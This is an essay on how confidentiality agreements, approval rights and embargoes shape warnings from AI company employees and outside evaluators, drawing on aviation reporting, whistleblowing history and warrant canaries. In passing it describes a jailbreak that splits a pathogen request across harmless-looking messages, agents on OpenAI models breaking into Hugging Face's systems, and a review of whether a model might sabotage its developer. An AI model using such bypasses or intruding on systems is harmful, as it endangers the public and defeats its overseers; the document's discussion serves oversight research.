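# Confidentiality as the price of access, and what it does to insiders' warnings

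## What insiders agree to when they are given access

Confidential access means that an organisation shows someone information it keeps from the public, and that person promises not to pass it on. This is an ordinary part of working life. Engineers accept it when they join a company, accountants when they audit one, and members of parliament when an intelligence agency briefs them. Anyone who holds such information is an insider, whether or not the organisation employs them.

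Insiders matter to public safety because they are often the only people who can notice a danger before it does harm. Older cases come from medicine, the tobacco industry and intelligence work. The main current case is the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety-test results. In the meantime, as Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* pointed out, it was unclear whether Google had tested the model at all, though some people inside Google must have known.

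An insider promises silence before she knows what the promise will cover. When she signs, she cannot judge how much harm her silence about a serious fault would do, because nobody may know of the fault yet. She could insist on an exception for serious dangers, but she would have to word it before seeing any, and the organisation has reason to resist loose wording that a disgruntled employee could later stretch. If she refuses to sign, she stays free to speak but doesn't get the access she would need to learn of a fault.

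### Who the insiders are and what they see

Employees usually see the most, and over the longest time, including the drafts, arguments and abandoned plans that never reach a published report. An outside evaluator, a person or organisation that tests a company's AI systems or practices but is not employed by it, tends to see much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that such evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Some get more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving testers early versions of unreleased models, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.

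Since autumn 2026 a few embedded evaluators have also worked inside the companies, with access to some internal systems and staff. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, have Anthropic hardware, office space and system access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, and their access depends on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi argues that this falls short of the employee-level access pledged by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

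Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also work on unreleased models, but only with the company's permission. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the institute could not verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Companies also have no obligation to act on what such testers tell them.

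Directors see what managers bring to the board and can act on it. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, said at a trial that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) observes that outsiders still lack details of when and why. Legislators who oversee secret agencies depend heavily on briefings that the agencies prepare.

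### What each instrument forbids

The basic contract is the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids sharing specified non-public information. What it covers can be very broad. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, confidential information includes whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products and research, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement itself. The evaluator may use this information only to perform the services and may not disclose it to anyone else. Information is exempt if it is already public, if the evaluator already had it, or if a third party rightfully supplied it. One excerpt also ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and permits disclosures required by a law or court order, as long as the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding.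 None of the excerpts contains an exception for warnings that the evaluator volunteers.

An NDA leaves people free to criticise an organisation based on public facts. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to make even that criticism. An equity condition makes an employee's vested equity, the shares or share-like units she has already earned, depend on her signing the promise or on her silence afterwards. Futurism reported in 2024, citing a Vox investigation, that OpenAI's exit papers once combined a lifelong ban on criticism with the possible loss of vested equity.

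The terms that matter most to evaluators are those about reports. An approval right lets a company block a report's publication. OpenAI's excerpts include one, which requires evaluators to submit their work and obtain written approval "prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published wording does not limit refusals to those grounds. METR (2025) published its review of OpenAI's tests on the model gpt-oss-120b under such a term. One reference to a confidential draft was removed, and the conclusions did not change.

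A right to redact is weaker than a right to approve publication, because the company can remove specified information but the report still appears. Reuters reported that Anthropic uses both. Evaluators on the lowest of its three tiers of access need approval to publish, according to Reuters, while those on the upper two don't, though Anthropic can require redactions and the evaluators can challenge these in public. The effect of a redaction right depends largely on the permitted grounds. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has published terms, quoted by thezvi, that let OpenAI request the redaction of confidential information but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". That information can include the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers may see the conclusion but be unable to check it.

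An embargo forbids publication until a given date or event. OpenAI's excerpts don't use the word, but they have this effect because they treat results from any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date as confidential. "Model" includes versions and snapshots, so an evaluator who finds a fault in an early snapshot may have to withhold that finding even after OpenAI releases a later one. If OpenAI abandons the model before release, the embargo never ends.

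A security clearance is a government's permission to see classified information, granted after a background check and in return for a promise to keep the information secret. Holders may share what they learn only with other cleared people who need it for their work. Leaking classified material can be a crime, whereas breaking an NDA is normally a matter for a civil court. Members of the US Congress can see classified material because of their office, without going through the clearance process, but the secrecy rules still apply to them.

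### Why organisations ask for silence

The most familiar reason for confidentiality is to protect trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies worry embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and that the measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from embedding at two companies at once. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* broadly favours whistleblowing but grants that executives "rightly fear" giving their own staff free rein to release trade secrets in its name.

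Each outsider with access to an unreleased model adds a security risk, because someone who broke into an evaluator's systems might reach the model through them or learn that it exists. METR's staff therefore accept limits on what they can say and see (METR, 2026). They refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, even in conversations where both parties know which model it is, and only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. METR also warns them that merely confirming that it lacks access to something gives information away, by elimination.

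A company that shows its lawyers' advice to outsiders also risks losing the privilege that keeps the advice out of court. This is probably why Anthropic withholds privileged material from METR.

Candid internal discussion is harder to put a value on, and outside reporting can easily damage it. Staff who expect to read their doubts in someone else's report may stop voicing them or writing them down. Whatever the motive, Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

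Some information is dangerous whoever publishes it. For example, a full account of how a model's safeguards against bioweapon requests fail also shows readers how to get around them.

Some evidence suggests that companies do not use these reasons merely as pretexts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might act against its developer or users. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR, which had read the full text, judged that publishing any of the five would harm Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. It had two minor objections: one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and part of another could have been published with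 little harm. This evidence deserves limited weight, because it concerns one report from one company and METR depends on companies for access. It also leaves out the hard cases, in which the fact an evaluator would warn about may itself be the company's secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs in order to judge a model's risk.

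### Law, money and the next invitation

Insiders who keep quiet do so for at least three different reasons, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

A legal bar is a contract or statute that forbids disclosure. An insider who ignores it faces an injunction, a claim for damages or, with classified material, prosecution. Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company. Transformer reported that at a public event in London in late 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the talk came near Facebook. A statute may override the contract if it makes the report a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation.

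A financial penalty can silence people even when no law forbids them to speak. The clearest example is a condition on their equity, but the penalty doesn't have to be part of a secrecy agreement. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without showing cause, and Transformer noted that dismissed employees could lose lucrative future payouts. An employee considering a warning has to guess whether the company would dismiss her for it, and whether she could prove that was the reason.

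Insiders can fear losing future access even without a contract clause or a threat. In summer 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two nonprofits stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. Reuters reported that they also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. That concern was about access for evaluators in general as much as METR's own. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

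This fear cannot always be separated from plain trustworthiness. METR instructs its staff to use only public information when they comment on an AI company. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but outside official communications they should avoid blanket statements, such as that no company is close to a given capability. A company that has shared secrets with METR could reasonably want these rules, but they also keep a worried researcher from hinting at what she has seen.

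### An invented case

Suppose Ines works for a small testing organization, and a company gives her four weeks with an unreleased model. In the third week, she finds that users can get past the safeguards almost every time by splitting a request for help with a pathogen across several harmless-looking messages. The company thanks her but doesn't change its release date. Who is she allowed to tell?

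An insider who finds a fault in a company's model and has signed only a broad NDA may tell the company and any colleagues the agreement covers. She may not tell a journalist, or a rival company whose model could have the same fault. A court could compel her to answer questions, but somebody would first have to know what to ask. She can approach a regulator only if the contract or a statute allows it.

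If the contract gives the company an approval right, Ines can write up the fault, but the company decides whether anyone outside reads it. With only a redaction right, the company strikes out the method, which Ines might well have left out herself, and the public still learns that the safeguards failed. If the company also strikes out the success rate, readers can't tell whether the safeguards fail rarely or almost every time. Ines will therefore want the right to add a redaction statement, a public note on whether the missing material mattered to her conclusions.

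If the embargo ends when the model is released, she can publish from that date, though depending on the wording she may first have to repeat the test on the public version. If the fault is still there, people will already have access to the model by the time her warning reaches them.

If Ines were a former employee who still held shares in the company, a non-disparagement clause in her exit agreement would forbid her to call the release reckless, even after a stranger had found the same fault in the public model and posted it online. An equity condition would let her speak, but she might lose shares worth more than her house if she did.

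If a government agency had run the test and classified the result, she could brief cleared officials who needed to know, perhaps in more detail than any public report would include. But she might not be able to tell the head of her own testing body, and she could go to prison for leaking the result.

An outside tester can face pressure to soften a warning even if she has signed no gag clause, owns no shares in the company, does no classified work and has a contract that lets her publish what she likes. If her employer hopes to test the company's next model in the spring, her employer's director might ask her whether the summary really has to include the word "serious".

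## What confidential access is worth

The case for accepting confidentiality is that the public loses nothing through Ines's silence, since she could not have found the fault without access. Her access also gives the company a chance to fix the fault before release. METR, too, needed confidential access to reach its verdict on Anthropic's redactions.

Access also helps people do better work. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a career-advice post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists stronger models, more computing power, more information and stronger collaborators among the possible advantages for safety researchers. It argues that some jobs reduce risk even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall.

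### How far ahead insiders are

The case for signing is weaker if outsiders soon learn the same things anyway. *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post by Buck and Anders on Redwood Research's blog, tries to estimate how much an insider's information is worth. Buck imagined a crystal ball that would tell him everything he would know n months from now, including rumours. He asked how large n would have to be for the ball to be as useful to him in making AI go well as a frontier AI company's private information. His median guess was 2.5 months, and the company staff he asked gave a similar median.

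Buck is a well-connected outsider who talks to company researchers all the time and sometimes hears things that sound like leaks. A regulator or journalist without such friends presumably knows less. But even an employee learns mainly about her own company, and not everything about it. Buck guesses that being a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between a researcher like him and the chief executive.

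Buck thinks the most valuable private knowledge concerns safety work. Employees know much more than outsiders about how their company trains a model to behave well, what goes wrong, and how staff deal with it. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He says the details of how frontier companies do this are largely unknown outside them. Employees can also see how colleagues react to evidence that a model is misbehaving, which isn't really secret but is hard to judge from a distance. Some employees told him that inside information had moderately changed their view of the risk, while others said it hadn't changed their view much.

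He ranks knowledge of what new models can do second. Insiders used to have this knowledge long before the public. OpenAI finished the main training run of GPT-4 about seven months before release, and it kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Competition has since pushed companies to release faster. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model, it still published test results a month after staff began using the model. Insiders also get surprised. The reaction to ChatGPT seems to have astonished the people who built it.

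Buck puts algorithms and model architecture last. Models whose weights anyone can download aren't far behind closed ones, which suggests to him that the companies have few big secrets, and he doubts that most of them matter for safety. He grants that OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to balance a model's size against its training data before DeepMind published the result, and that OpenAI was at first secretive about training models to reason in writing before they answer.

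Buck says he isn't very sure of the total and would like someone to run a proper survey. He expects the lead to shrink while companies race to release, then perhaps to grow a lot if one company pulls ahead by using AI to speed up its own research. That company would have less reason to release its best models, and two months would by then bring far more progress.

Readers who replied to Buck and Anders mostly thought the post had left things out. One argued that insiders learn by running their own experiments, so reading all of a company's files would be worth less than working there. Another wrote that people inside a company think about an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will work. The same reader had the impression that companies had many trade secrets, and found this hard to reconcile with the claim that open models are close behind. A third disputed that claim, because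 open models do relatively worse outside coding and agentic tasks and may have seen more of the test questions in training, but agreed that the companies have little secret knowledge. One reply said that the companies already publish a fair amount about character training.

The estimate has a more serious limit for anyone worried about suppressed warnings, because the crystal ball shows only what eventually gets out, at least as rumour. It would never show a test result that a company buried for good. Insiders could therefore have a small average lead and still know of a few dangers that outsiders never hear about, which are the dangers where an insider matters most.

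### Signing compared with staying out

Suppose a company has a serious fault, and an expert must decide whether to sign a confidentiality agreement or stay outside. A simple model of her choice uses three probabilities. Let q be the chance that she learns of the fault. Once she knows, i is the chance that she gets the company to fix it, and w is the chance that she warns the public effectively. The model treats these two outcomes as exclusive, so the chance of one or the other is i + w. An outsider can only warn, so for her i is zero.

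Inside value = q_in × (i + w_in)

Outside value = q_out × w_out

All the numbers in this table are invented. Under these assumptions, the insider is four times as likely to learn of the fault (0.6 against 0.15) and has a one-in-four chance of getting it fixed.

| Choice | Fault fixed internally | Public warned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay outside (w_out = 0.8) | 0 | 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 | 0.12 |
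| Sign with little freedom to warn (w_in = 0.05) | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Sign with more freedom to warn (w_in = 0.4) | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.39 |

On these numbers she should sign even a restrictive agreement, because signing is worth 0.18 and staying outside is worth 0.12. But if she signs, the public would hear of the fault in only 3% of cases instead of 12%. Most of the benefit of signing comes from her influence inside the company, which she has to guess. If i is 0.15, the two choices are worth the same. If it is 0.1, signing is worth 0.09 and she does better outside. Her guess matters much less if the agreement gives her more freedom to warn. With w_in at 0.4, signing is worth 0.24 even if the company never fixes anything.

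The model counts a warning after release the same as one before, and a half-hearted fix the same as a full one. It leaves out the size of the harm, the consequences the insider faces for speaking, and the possibility that the company would have found and fixed the fault without her. For an employee, it also leaves out the effects of the rest of her job. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises against joining any frontier AI company, objects mainly that most safety work there helps the company build more powerful AI models or gives it an excuse to.

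The essay also objects to joining a company in order to raise the alarm later. Companies are likely to reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, and more strictly as the stakes rise, so a new recruit's q_in may be far below 0.6. She can probably warn only once, because the company can move her away from sensitive work even if the law stops it from dismissing her. This gives her a reason to save her warning for something worse, and she may wait too long. The evidence that alarms her may also not persuade a politician who lacks her background. These objections are weaker for someone who already has senior access, and the essay grants that some of these people say privately that they would speak up.

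### When every expert signs

A choice that is best for one expert can be bad if all experts make it. Suppose ten experts face the same choice, with the same invented numbers. If all ten stay outside and investigate independently, the chance that at least one finds the fault and warns effectively is 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%. Assuming independence overstates their chances, because in practice outsiders often rely on the same few leaks.

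If all ten sign the restrictive agreement, at least one of them will almost certainly learn of the fault. But if managers would give the same answer whoever asked, ten requests for a fix succeed no more often than one, or 25% of the time. In the remaining cases, each expert has a 4% chance of both learning of the fault and warning about it, so the overall chance that at least one of them warns the public is about 25%. The total chance of a fix or a public warning is therefore about 50%, well below the 72% for staying out.

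Each expert can still have a good reason to sign. If the other nine stay outside, the tenth raises the total from 72% to 74% by signing. If the other nine have signed, the total is 54% if she stays outside and 50% if she signs. An expert who cared only about preventing harm and knew what everyone else had done would therefore refuse once enough others had signed. But experts often don't know who else has signed, and signing may bring them money or data that they can't get elsewhere. If they all sign, the only people free to speak publicly will be those without inside knowledge.

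Something similar nearly happened after BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP faced hundreds of lawsuits, and its lawyers approached marine scientists along the coast. Lea, who ran research at the University of South Alabama, recalls in *BP, Corporate R&D, and the University* that the lawyers offered scientists there new studies that they could not publish for three years or longer. The contract allowed their other research only if it did not conflict with the work for BP, and the university couldn't tell whether that ruled out all their other research in the Gulf. The university told the lawyers that its staff would sign nothing that limited publication, sent them a template on those terms, and never heard back.

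Others did sign. According to CBS News' *BP Tries to Limit Release of Oil Spill Research*, BP confirmed hiring more than a dozen scientists but denied restricting what academics could say about scientific data. A dean at Louisiana State University thought that researchers who wanted to study the spill might have few alternatives, because there was little federal money. The government asked for similar contracts. Mark Davis, a water-law scholar at Tulane, told CBS News that each side would try to recruit as many experts as possible, which would take their knowledge out of the public domain. He didn't think this was wrong, since those were the rules of litigation. This is a reason not to blame BP alone, since all the experts can end up doing confidential work even if everyone who hires them behaves normally.

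Experts can resist more easily as a group. Researchers who studied genetically modified crops in the United States depended on the seed companies, whose purchase agreements barred research without permission. Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* recounts that in February 2009, two dozen scientists from 17 corn-growing states told the Environmental Protection Agency that the companies were keeping them from doing their public duty. Most remained anonymous because they still needed seeds and feared reprisals, according to Scientific American's *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?*. The industry's trade association met with scientists and agreed to changes. Cornucopia Institute's *No Seeds, No Independent Research* (2011) pointed out that the remedy was partial because companies could back out of the new deals, the public didn't know their scope, and scientists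 at universities without a deal got nothing.

### What access does to judgement

So far the expert's judgement has stayed the same whether or not she signs. Daniel Ellsberg thought that access to secrets changes it. He was an analyst at the Pentagon and the Rand Corporation, and in 1971 he gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. In his 2002 memoir, *Secrets*, he describes a talk in late 1968 with Henry Kissinger, who was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger had handled top secret material before, but Ellsberg warned him about the fifteen or twenty higher clearances he would now receive.

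Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would first feel exhilarated, and then foolish for having written about presidents' decisions for years without knowing what they knew. After about two weeks, he would forget that he had ever lacked the information and start to think of everyone without it as a fool. He would need two or three years to learn how often the secret material was wrong or incomplete. In the meantime, whenever an outsider spoke, he would ask himself, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said that asking this is so tiring that people give it up and stop listening. They also have to hide what they know, so they begin to treat outsiders as people to manage. Ellsberg compared the secrets to the potion with which Circe turned shipwrecked sailors into swine, so that they could no longer speak or help each other find the way home.

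Kissinger listened soberly, but Ellsberg thought it was too early for him to understand, because he didn't have the clearances yet.

This is one man's recollection, published more than thirty years later, and *Who Will Tell the People?*, a largely admiring review in The Nation, cautioned that Ellsberg's view of his dealings with other people is open to question. But he said he had seen the effect in his superiors, his colleagues and himself, and the mechanism does not depend on what was said in that room. The same thing could easily happen at an AI company. One of the replies to Buck and Anders similarly said that employees who believe they hold the secret to some capability may disregard outside research on it.

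Access can also lead people to overrate their own influence. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, described an "effectiveness trap" in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), in which officials with doubts about the war held back so that their colleagues would still listen to them on later issues. He also saw the government make dissenters comfortable. George Ball, an undersecretary of state, became the official devil's advocate on Vietnam. His colleagues asked him to speak from time to time, everybody felt better, and the escalation continued. In the model's terms, Ball could have mistaken a regular hearing for a high i. Thomson conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner.

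Ellsberg had a blunter explanation for why well-placed people fail to notice things. "Anyone can be as dumb as he has to be to keep his job," he told an interviewer in The Harvard Crimson's *Haiphong, Kissinger and William Colby* (1974).

None of this makes staying out effective. The Harvard Crimson's *A Moral Purity Trap* (1968), by an academic who disagreed with Thomson's kind of criticism, asked whether Thomson's resignation or anyone else's had helped change policy, and suggested that people who avoid complicity achieve little beyond easing their consciences. The writer thought working officials had contempt for the opinions of academics outside government. If Ellsberg was right about clearances, secrecy partly causes that contempt, which lowers w_out whenever the people who need warning are insiders.

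Ellsberg's case also shows the value of access. He could copy the Pentagon Papers only because he was authorised to hold them. But he faced charges carrying up to 115 years in prison before the court dismissed the case, and few insiders would take that risk.

### Secrecy that protects the reporter

The agreements discussed so far protect the organisation by keeping the facts secret. American aviation has a system that publishes the facts but keeps the reporter's name secret.

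The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but it had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

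The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It expected people to report more freely if their names never reached the regulator, so it soon handed over the handling of reports to NASA, which does not police pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. To keep it independent, NASA bars the system's analysts and managers from having ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

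Anyone, including pilots, mechanics and flight attendants, can send in a report by post or online. According to NASA (2021), two analysts read it within three to five days to look for urgent hazards. The reporter's name and contact details are on a separate strip, which lets the analysts call with questions. As FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains, NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. The analysts also delete details that could identify the reporter or anyone the report mentions. The remaining text can go into a monthly newsletter, a database that anyone can search, and alerts to the organisations able to fix the problem.

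The FAA has agreed not to ask NASA for anything that would identify people in these reports, and its own rules forbid it to use the reports to punish those people. It also rewards reporting. The FAA may still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it will not fine the person or suspend her licence if she can prove that she reported the incident to NASA within ten days of the violation or of when she should have known about it. Her proof is usually the returned strip.

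This immunity is narrow. It covers only inadvertent violations, and it excludes crimes, accidents, cases that reveal a lack of competence, and anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the name attached. The FAA's circular contains no promise about what an employer will do if it works out who reported.

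The system has received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts from them. NASA says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, among other changes. But NASA admits nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

An AI company could not simply copy this arrangement. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and one pilot's near miss is hard to trace among thousands. If only five people at a company have seen a test result, removing the name from a report about it would not protect the person who wrote it. A pilot who reports a misread altitude also gives away no trade secrets, whereas an AI company might regard an entire warning as confidential.

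## Why the silence of bound insiders tells the public little

Outsiders tend to take it as a good sign when no insider has complained about an organisation, and sometimes they are right. If a new runway had confusing markings, thousands of pilots would see them, and each could report them to NASA with little to fear, so a year without a report would be good evidence that the markings were fine. If Ines says nothing when her company releases its model, that is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because she would probably stay silent whatever she had found.

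### The calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much weaker. Let p be the probability of serious harm that an outsider starts with. Let s be the chance that at least one insider speaks publicly if the harm is real, and f the chance that one raises a false alarm if it isn't. The chance that the harm is real and everyone stays silent is p(1 − s). The chance that there is no harm and everyone stays silent is (1 − p)(1 − f). The probability of harm, given silence, is therefore

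P(harm | silence) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table uses invented numbers and a starting probability of 20%. Its last column comes from the matching formula for a warning, ps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

| Insiders | s | f | Harm, given silence | Harm, given a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to speak | 0.8 | 0.05 | 5% | 80% |
| Bound to silence | 0.1 | 0.01 | 18.5% | 71% |

Silence from insiders who are free to speak cuts the outsider's estimate from 20% to 5%, but the estimate barely changes if contracts bind them. Silence lowers the estimate only to the extent that s is larger than f.

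A warning from a bound insider is still strong evidence, partly because the contracts also deter false alarms. But with these numbers, the public hears a warning, true or false, in under 3% of cases, compared with 20% when insiders are free to speak.

Outsiders have to guess s, and they will guess too high if they don't know about the contracts. OpenAI's old exit agreements made this mistake likely because they also barred signers from revealing that the agreements existed. An outsider who assumed former staff were free to speak would have used the top row of the table when the bottom row applied.

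### Why more insiders may not help

It seems natural to think that a secret shared by many people will come out. If n insiders know of the harm and each independently has a chance r of speaking, then

s = 1 − (1 − r)^n

In the earlier model, an expert who signed the restrictive agreement had a 3% chance of both learning of a fault and warning the public about it. With five such people, s would be 14%. With fifty, it would be 78%, close to the figure for the free insiders in the table. Here n is the number of people in a position to learn of the harm, which may be far smaller than the company's staff.

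The formula fails if the insiders' decisions depend on the same things. Colleagues often sign the same contract, hold the same kind of shares and hear about the same lawsuit. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company's lawyers frighten everyone into silence, and a 10% chance that they don't, in which case each insider speaks with probability 0.3. Each person's overall chance of speaking is still 3%, but s cannot exceed 10%, however many insiders there are. An outsider who heard nothing and assumed independence would put the probability of harm at about 5%, when it should be 18.5%.

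Secrecy can also stop insiders from finding each other. Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, described this among companies that had received secret FBI demands for customer data. A company that wanted to challenge its gag order in court could not look for others in the same position, and might wrongly conclude that it was alone in objecting. The government then cited the small number of challenges as evidence that most recipients did not want to speak. Wexler pointed out that legal costs or fear of reprisal could also explain the small number.

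Insiders who know about each other may each wait for someone else to go first. In that case r falls as n rises, and telling more people the secret helps less than the formula predicts, even without a shared contract.

### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied a case where people should read silence the opposite way. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describe sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it.

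Suppose that product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that sellers can prove it at no cost. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 50, so sellers above 50 would gain by proving their quality. The remaining products would then average 25, so sellers above 25 would gain by speaking too. This continues until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain from speaking. In Milgrom's example of a salesman, buyers can therefore infer that whatever he withholds is unfavourable to his product.

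The argument works only if buyers know that the seller has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers still withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. He answered that investors can't be sure the manager has anything to disclose.

Suppose a quarter of the sellers have never tested their products, and buyers can't tell which ones. Sellers with scores below about 33 can then hide among them by staying silent. Half of the silent sellers have nothing to disclose, and their products average 50. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Buyers therefore value a silent seller's product at about 33, which is more than any of the hiding sellers would get by telling the truth. The untested sellers also get only about 33, even though their products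 average 50.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without test results left outsiders in the position of these buyers.

An external evaluator may have findings that she can't disclose, so the meaning of her silence depends on who caused it. Suppose everyone knows that she has tested a model, and the company, which must approve her reports, approves nine in ten clean ones but only one in ten damaging ones. If an outsider again starts with a 20% estimate of serious harm, a missing report should raise it to 69%. If only half of all models are tested this way, and outsiders can't tell which, a missing report should raise the estimate to just 30%. This gives a company a reason to keep the assessment itself secret, or to want a "silent exit", the option to leave an assessment without telling the public.

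If a blanket NDA stops the evaluator from publishing anything, good or bad, a missing report should leave the estimate at 20%. So an outsider who sees no report can't tell whether to worry without knowing the contract's terms. Those terms may be confidential too, as they are under the contract excerpts OpenAI has published.

People misread this kind of silence in 2025. The press had reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to weaken the encryption of its backups. British law forbids companies to disclose such orders, known as technical capability notices. The office of Ron Wyden, a US senator, asked several companies whether they had received one. In a public letter, Wyden (2025) wrote that Apple said it would not be allowed to tell Congress about a notice if it had one. Google gave much the same answer, while Meta flatly denied having received an order like the one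 reported about Apple.

Since a company without a notice was free to say so, Google's answer suggested that it had received one too, and heise online's *Even Google cannot deny the British surveillance order* read it that way. But the day after Wyden's letter, Google said that it had received no such notice (Stars and Stripes, 2025). It could have said this when Wyden's office first asked. Perhaps it preferred not to answer such questions at all, so that a later refusal would reveal nothing. The inference that Grossman and Milgrom would recommend was wrong here, because Google had good news but did not report it at first.

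### Warrant canaries

The article on Google also included a small attempt at a remedy, a statement that the writer had not received a notice himself and could say so only while it was true. Internet companies have used the same device for years. It is called a "warrant canary", after the birds that coal miners took underground because carbon monoxide would affect the birds first.

*What is a warrant canary?*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains how a company can signal that it has received a secret demand for records. The FBI can demand customer records with a national security letter, which usually forbids the recipient to reveal that the letter exists. A company that has received none may say so in regular reports. If a letter arrives, the company leaves that statement out of its next report, and readers can infer why.

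Warrant canaries, published statements that a company has received no secret orders, rest on the theory that a government may be able to order a company to keep quiet but not to lie. American courts have rarely upheld orders that compel speech, and when EFF wrote its guide in 2014, it knew of no case that upheld either compelled false speech or a canary. Wexler thought an order to keep publishing a false canary would have to pass the strictest constitutional test. The theory doesn't work everywhere. Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* warns that in Australia, for several types of warrant, even quietly removing the statement may be illegal.

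Once an American company has received any secret demand, the law also lets it report the number only in bands that start at zero, such as 0 to 249. Twitter wanted to publish exact figures, including "zero" for any type of demand it had not received. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), with opinions by Bress and VanDyke, a federal appeals court upheld the FBI's refusal, accepting that exact figures could show adversaries which services the government watches. But a company with no demands has no reason to use the bands, as EFF pointed out. When Pinterest changed its figure from "0" to "0–249" in 2015, readers could reasonably guess that it had received a secret demand.

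In practice most changes are harder to interpret. EFF and several partners ran Canary Watch for a year, and it was tracking almost seventy canaries when they closed it. Companies forgot to update their statements, published them late, reworded them or moved them to another address. Some canaries vanished and came back unchanged. EFF concluded that canaries give "interesting, but not definitive information". When Apple dropped its canary in 2014, observers speculated that it had received a secret order, but Wexler thought Apple had probably just changed the format of its report.

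False alarms matter because real orders are presumably rare. Suppose that 5% of companies receive a secret order in a given year and all of them remove their canaries, while 5% of the others let theirs lapse through carelessness. Only about half of the missing canaries would then be due to an order.

A denial may not settle the matter either. In 2018 the storage company SpiderOak began replacing its warrant canary with a general transparency report, and users took this as a signal. The company replied that the canary had merely changed. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, objected that any change to a canary amounts to its death. He thought the company had either received a letter and had to pretend otherwise, or had misunderstood the idea of a canary, and that outsiders couldn't know which. An employee wrote in the comments that SpiderOak had received no letter, warrant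 or subpoena, but another commenter replied that they didn't believe it.

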